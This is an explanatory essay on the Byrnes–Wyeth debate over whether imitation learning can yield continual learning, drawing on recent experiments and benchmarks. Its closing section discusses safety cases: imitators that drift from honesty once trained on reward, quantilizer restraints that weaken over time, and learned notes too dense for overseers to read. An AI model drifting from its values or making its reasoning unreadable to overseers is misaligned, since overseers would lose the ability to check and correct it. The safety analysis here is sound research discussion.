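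Learning an established subject is a different case. Suppose someone spends a month learning introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate this person before and after the month, but not the learning in between, or at least not in a way that would carry over to someone who spends years building a field that nobody has written about. So a copy of the researcher might seem to learn whatever other people have already learned, because it can skip to the result. The argument concerns fields that nobody has worked out yet, where the copy can't do this.

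The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which Byrnes supports by arguing that running many large learning algorithms side by side to see which one matches the data would take far too much compute. Even ambitious searches over learning algorithms choose among options that take only about 100 bits to specify, far fewer than the code of a real one. This is good evidence about deliberate searches, but ordinary training might produce a rough learning rule without searching through complete ones. In a small example reported by one commenter, a network learned to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines. Its training covered only 50 steps, but once frozen it kept learning successfully up to the 100th. That method needs to store only a few numbers for each machine, whereas a Q network's knowledge is spread over all its weights.

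Byrnes doesn't think a way of learning has been shown to be imitable by larger experiments of this kind, which train transformers on the learning histories of other programs. Someone who watches a friend take an hour to beat the boss in a video game can then do it in five minutes without having learned how to learn. A fair test would end the training record while the teacher is still improving, then check whether the student goes on to outperform everything in it. A commenter cited a graph in which the student improved much faster than its teacher, but then agreed that it didn't show this.

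### From 2500 to 3500

Byrnes had already put a version of this test to Wyeth, whose plan for raising an AI's intelligence in small steps depends on imitation at every step. Wyeth had said that one could easily train a model to copy AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Byrnes agreed that copying AlphaZero at one moment is easy, and proposed a test of the harder task:

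1. Train AlphaZero until it reaches a rating of Elo 2500, about the level of a human grandmaster, and stop.
2. Train a transformer on the whole record of how AlphaZero got there, using every intermediate version if that helps.
3. Freeze the transformer, and have it extend the record by inference alone until it plays at Elo 3500.

On the Elo scale, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent can expect to score about 0.3 points in 100 games. The final system would therefore have to be far better than anything in its training data. Byrnes compares this to a person going from a confused understanding of a new subject to expertise over months or years.

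Wyeth first answered that it was "certainly false" that imitation would succeed, and added that someone would have to solve continual learning before language models could match people in general. Byrnes then asked why the plan expected imitation to capture years of human discovery if it couldn't capture AlphaZero's progress. Wyeth replied that the first answer was about current methods, and that future imitation learning would pass the test. The imitator should have the same chess simulator as AlphaZero and would have to play about as many games, but it wouldn't need to search or train in the same way.

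These two answers are about different tests. Byrnes's version rules out self-play and changes to the weights, but Wyeth's second answer allows at least self-play. A system that plays millions of new games finds out who wins them, and the record up to Elo 2500 doesn't contain those results. If the system improves by learning from them, its success would not show that imitation alone is enough.

Wyeth later described how a future imitator might be built. Its designers would start with a broad family of learning algorithms and use a person's behaviour to find the one that learns as she does. While running, the system would either change its weights by a rule acquired in training or keep an equally rich record in its activations. Wyeth doubted that ordinary text would be enough. The only training objective would still be to match the person. The proposal directly challenges the fifth premise,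 because a system can run a learning algorithm that it acquired through imitation. Byrnes agreed that such a search could work in principle if the family contained the right algorithm. It is still an open question whether anyone can write down a family that includes human learning and is small enough to search.

After the March argument, Wyeth agreed that fixed weights probably aren't enough for a model, but said that reasoning from this view had led to worse predictions about AI. Wyeth now leaned weakly towards thinking that modest changes would be enough, such as periodically retraining a model on its own reasoning.

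### Search written out as text

Gwern Branwen thought Byrnes was overrating the difficulty of getting a neural network to search. AlphaZero improves by looking ahead, correcting its estimate of each position and training on the corrections. Branwen described how a language model could do this for the board game Go by writing everything down:

1. Write out the board, with an estimate of how good each of the 361 points would be as a move.
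2. Imagine the 14 best moves and the 14 best replies to each, and write out the resulting boards.
3. Use those boards to correct the first estimates, for example by raising the value of a move that turned out better than it looked.
4. Train the model to predict the corrected estimates, then go on to another position.

The second step produces 196 boards of roughly 700 tokens each (a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol). The total is about 140,000 tokens, which fits within the 200,000 that a leading model could process at once when Branwen wrote.

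Byrnes had no particular objection, because the fourth step changes the weights. Byrnes claimed only that something has to change them, whether self-play, another kind of reinforcement learning or Branwen's scheme. Branwen's reply shows that search needs no special machinery outside the model. But in the fourth step the model trains on estimates improved by its own search, and no longer on a record of what a teacher did, so it would keep getting better at Go for the same reason AlphaZero does.

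### Notes in place of new weights

Other commenters denied that the weights have to change. A language model can leave itself notes, such as a reminder of where to look first when a certain bug reappears. It also stores activations for everything it has read and written in the current session, and uses them to produce each new word. One commenter saw little difference in principle between these stored activations and changed weights, since both affect what the model does next. If the model came up with the idea of a matrix and wrote a good explanation of it, the activations stored for that explanation could hold the concept for later use.

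Byrnes's answer depends on how a transformer computes. Each token passes through a stack of perhaps 100 layers. A layer can use what lower layers have computed about earlier tokens, but not what higher layers have computed, so producing one token involves at most 100 sequential steps. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom only if the model outputs it as a token, and a choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries at most 17 bits.

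Byrnes illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. A language model is trained on text without linear algebra or anything that builds on it. It then gets several linear algebra textbooks to read, with its weights fixed, and has to answer hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that it would fail. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices and how to multiply them. To a model that has none of these concepts, each sentence connects one meaningless thing to another. Any notes it writes add to the text it can't understand, and it has to make sense of all that text afresh for every token. A person with the same books would take weeks or months, but her brain would change as she read, and eventually the sentences would make sense. If she could send her notes back to herself at the start, they wouldn't save her much of that work.

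The commenter replied that the model could learn to write explanations suited to its own lowest layers, so that a short passage could bring a concept back. Reinforcement learning could reward it for explanations that worked. The process might be messy and very inefficient, but so was the human discovery of linear algebra. The commenter added that AI might automate AI research without learning many new concepts, because training has already taught it most of the ones it needs.

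The limit on depth makes notes harder to use, but they can still help. Suppose that understanding each new concept takes 10 layers on top of those needed for the concepts it builds on. A model with 100 layers can then handle a chain of 10 unfamiliar concepts. For the 11th, it needs notes that let it use some of the earlier ones without working them out again, as a student can multiply matrices by following a recipe. Byrnes grants that a model could in theory compute anything by following written rules, but doesn't count this as understanding. How far recipes can replace understanding as new concepts accumulate is still in dispute, and only experiments can settle that.

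### Models that only predict text

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, report an experiment close to the linear algebra one, which nobody had run when Byrnes described it. They trained language models on text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers, and showed them a few Python programs. The models then had 100 attempts at each of a set of programming problems. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. One model, shown a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

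This fits Byrnes's prediction, though the models slowly improved as they got larger. A handful of examples is also much less help than a textbook, and even the largest of the historical models, with 13 billion weights, is small by current standards. That model had also picked up some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, which shows that keeping a subject out of the training data is difficult. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model with an earlier cutoff. Researchers could come much closer to what Byrnes proposed by giving this model a textbook on general relativity, which Einstein worked out in 1915, and setting it problems that the book doesn't solve.

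Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, tested whether models could discover zero for themselves. They trained small models, with at most 124 million weights, on addition and subtraction problems in which zero was never one of the numbers or the answer, though the digit still appeared in answers such as 10. The models then failed on problems with zero, but they coped when the researchers held out other digits in the same way. The models improved substantially after training on tens or hundreds of examples with zero, and earlier training on ordinary English roughly halved the number they needed. So changing the weights taught these models something they couldn't work out with fixed weights. But the models were small and nobody explained zero to them in words, so the result is little evidence of what a large model could learn from an explanation.

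### Changing the weights in use

A method called TTT-E2E supports Wyeth's view that a system can keep changing its weights while prediction remains its only objective. *Learning Long Context at Inference* describes the method's two training loops. In the inner loop, the model reads 1,000 tokens at a time and adjusts some of its weights after each chunk to predict that chunk better. The outer loop measures how well the model predicts after these adjustments and changes the model's weights so that future adjustments will help more. This trains the model, before anyone uses it, to learn from what it reads. NVIDIA reports that in tests with models of 3 billion weights, the researchers found no limit to how well the method scaled to longer texts.

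The fifth premise therefore doesn't hold in general, because engineers can build weight changes into a system whose only goal is to predict. This is still some way from imitating how a person learns. The method was built to handle long texts, and the results don't show a model becoming an expert over months. To learn how the researcher changes, the outer loop would need long records of people learning, and a year of one person's work would be only one such record. A copy working alone on a new problem would have none of her work to predict, so it would have to learn from its own output or from the results of its actions.

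Each existing way of updating a model fails at something. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight of them on a small assistant model, Qwen3-8B. When the model had to learn tool use, then finance, then biology, a method that only rewrote the model's instructions gained almost 40% on finance but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. *Self-distillation*, which trains each new version of a model to stay close to the previous one, was the only method that finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects.

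The ranking changed when the model had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia. Self-distillation lowered its score on facts that had stayed the same from about 0.30 to 0.15. A reinforcement learning method raised the score on changed facts by up to 6.2 points without a corresponding loss on the others. But the same method got worse at predicting share prices from company reports, where the reward was mostly noise, while self-distillation improved on later years. These results suggest that training a model to copy an earlier version of itself is a poor way to correct its beliefs, which a copy of the researcher would have to do whenever an experiment proved her wrong. They don't show that learning always needs a reward.

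### Systems that also learn from reward

The leading AI systems show what AI with fixed weights can do, but they were also trained with rewards, so they provide only indirect evidence about pure imitation. If such a system learns well, the reward training may be the reason, but if it learns badly, systems trained by imitation alone would probably struggle too.

In *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading models documents containing knowledge absent from their training, such as the complete legal system of an invented country. Without the documents, one model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With the documents, the ten models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. They averaged 11.8% on the hardest kind of task, which included working out laws from experimental data.

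These scores understate how much of each task the models get right. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion, and there are about 17 per task. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to something in the task or the document, usually an explicit statement. Many failures may therefore be overlooked details, which is a different problem from the one Byrnes describes. The models are also about a year old. Their scores are poor evidence that a frozen model can't use new concepts, and the rise from under 1% to 23.7% shows that it can use some.

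Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured learning more directly by running each system with and without its earlier experience. In one task, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure labels, and halfway through some of the labels change. Its score for learning is

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

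A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best system tested gained 25.4%, and it kept its whole history in view. Systems with special tools for managing memories generally did worse. Systems often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback. These results support Byrnes's view that notes are a poor substitute for learning, at least with the note-taking methods available in mid-2026.

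Results are similar on a newer test with longer sequences of work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels, and later levels build on earlier ones. The models' weights stay fixed, but the systems can keep notes and reusable procedures. The best system, which used Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. These figures combine what the model could already do with what it learned during the tasks, so they can't be compared with a gain of 25.4%.

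Success on long tasks doesn't refute Byrnes either. One commenter pointed out that ten years ago the same argument would have seemed to rule out software tasks that take a person eight hours, since a person learns while doing them. Byrnes replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do such tasks without learning anything new. That may be right, but then hardly any task in a well-documented field can count against the argument.

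Mathematics is a harder test, because a new proof isn't in the training data. Zeng and colleagues mention systems that solved 8 of the 12 problems in a leading university competition and helped to solve an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI has since settled some of the most famous open problems. These results show that such systems can do more than repeat what people have written. They are weaker evidence about continual learning, because a proof may combine existing concepts in a new way without adding a concept for later work to build on. The systems also relied heavily on methods other than imitation. Zeng and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress to reinforcement learning and similar techniques, which suit mathematics because a computer can check a formal proof. When a commenter cited one such system as a sign that AI could teach itself new ideas, Byrnes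 answered that it had relied on a proof checker, whereas people did mathematics for thousands of years without one.

### What the safety case still covers

If Byrnes is right, developers who want an imitator to keep learning will have to add a second objective, and Cohen and Hutter's argument will apply only to the part that imitates. Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man from people who are always nice to the ghosts. If it then keeps learning by trying to raise its score, it will soon stop being nice to them. Similarly, a copy of the researcher might start out with her honesty and then learn from a reward for successful experiments. Evidence that it was a good copy at the start would not show whether it would stay honest, because that would depend on the reward and the learning method.

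Using the original copy as a restraint would help less and less. A quantilizer that picks from the frozen copy's answers is limited to what she might have said before she learned anything new. After a year of discoveries, the frozen copy would hardly ever give some of the best answers. The restraint would then either block those answers or have to be so loose that it gave little protection.

Training a model to write better notes raises a related problem, even though its weights don't change during use. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests scoring a model on how well it does later tasks using its own notes, with a penalty for length. This rewards results, so the case for pure imitation doesn't cover it either. The paper also acknowledges that the notes might become too dense for people to read easily, in which case overseers could no longer check what the system had learned.

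Developers could instead stick to pure imitation and accept copies that don't learn. Byrnes thinks the copies would then be so much less capable that Wyeth's plan would fail. Wyeth wasn't worried about imitation lagging behind, because a dangerous AI would also need to cope with situations unlike its training data, and imitators should gain that ability at about the same time. Byrnes objected that other methods might gain it when imitation can't. If no human had ever played Go, an imitator would have nothing to copy, but AlphaZero could still master the game. This objection seems correct, so the safety of imitators would not protect anyone from systems that learn in other ways.

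Continual learning would also make it hard to keep the advisor in Wyeth's plan only slightly ahead of the person or copy it advises. Nobody can tell how good a learning system will be at cybersecurity, for example, until it has studied it for a long time, and it may have new ideas while giving advice.

Wyeth's preferred solution is a system that learns as a person does by imitating her learning. It would keep a single objective. Byrnes asked why anyone would then need the rest of the plan, since a million copies running at 100 times human speed could work on AI safety directly. Wyeth answered that it may be hard to imitate a person faithfully for 1,000 years, and that it isn't clear what a correct imitation would be, since nobody has lived that long. At 100 times human speed, a copy would have 1,000 years of experience after ten years. Long before then, it would have gone beyond any record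 of how a person's knowledge and values change, and even a perfect copy of the researcher might come to want things that she would reject today.
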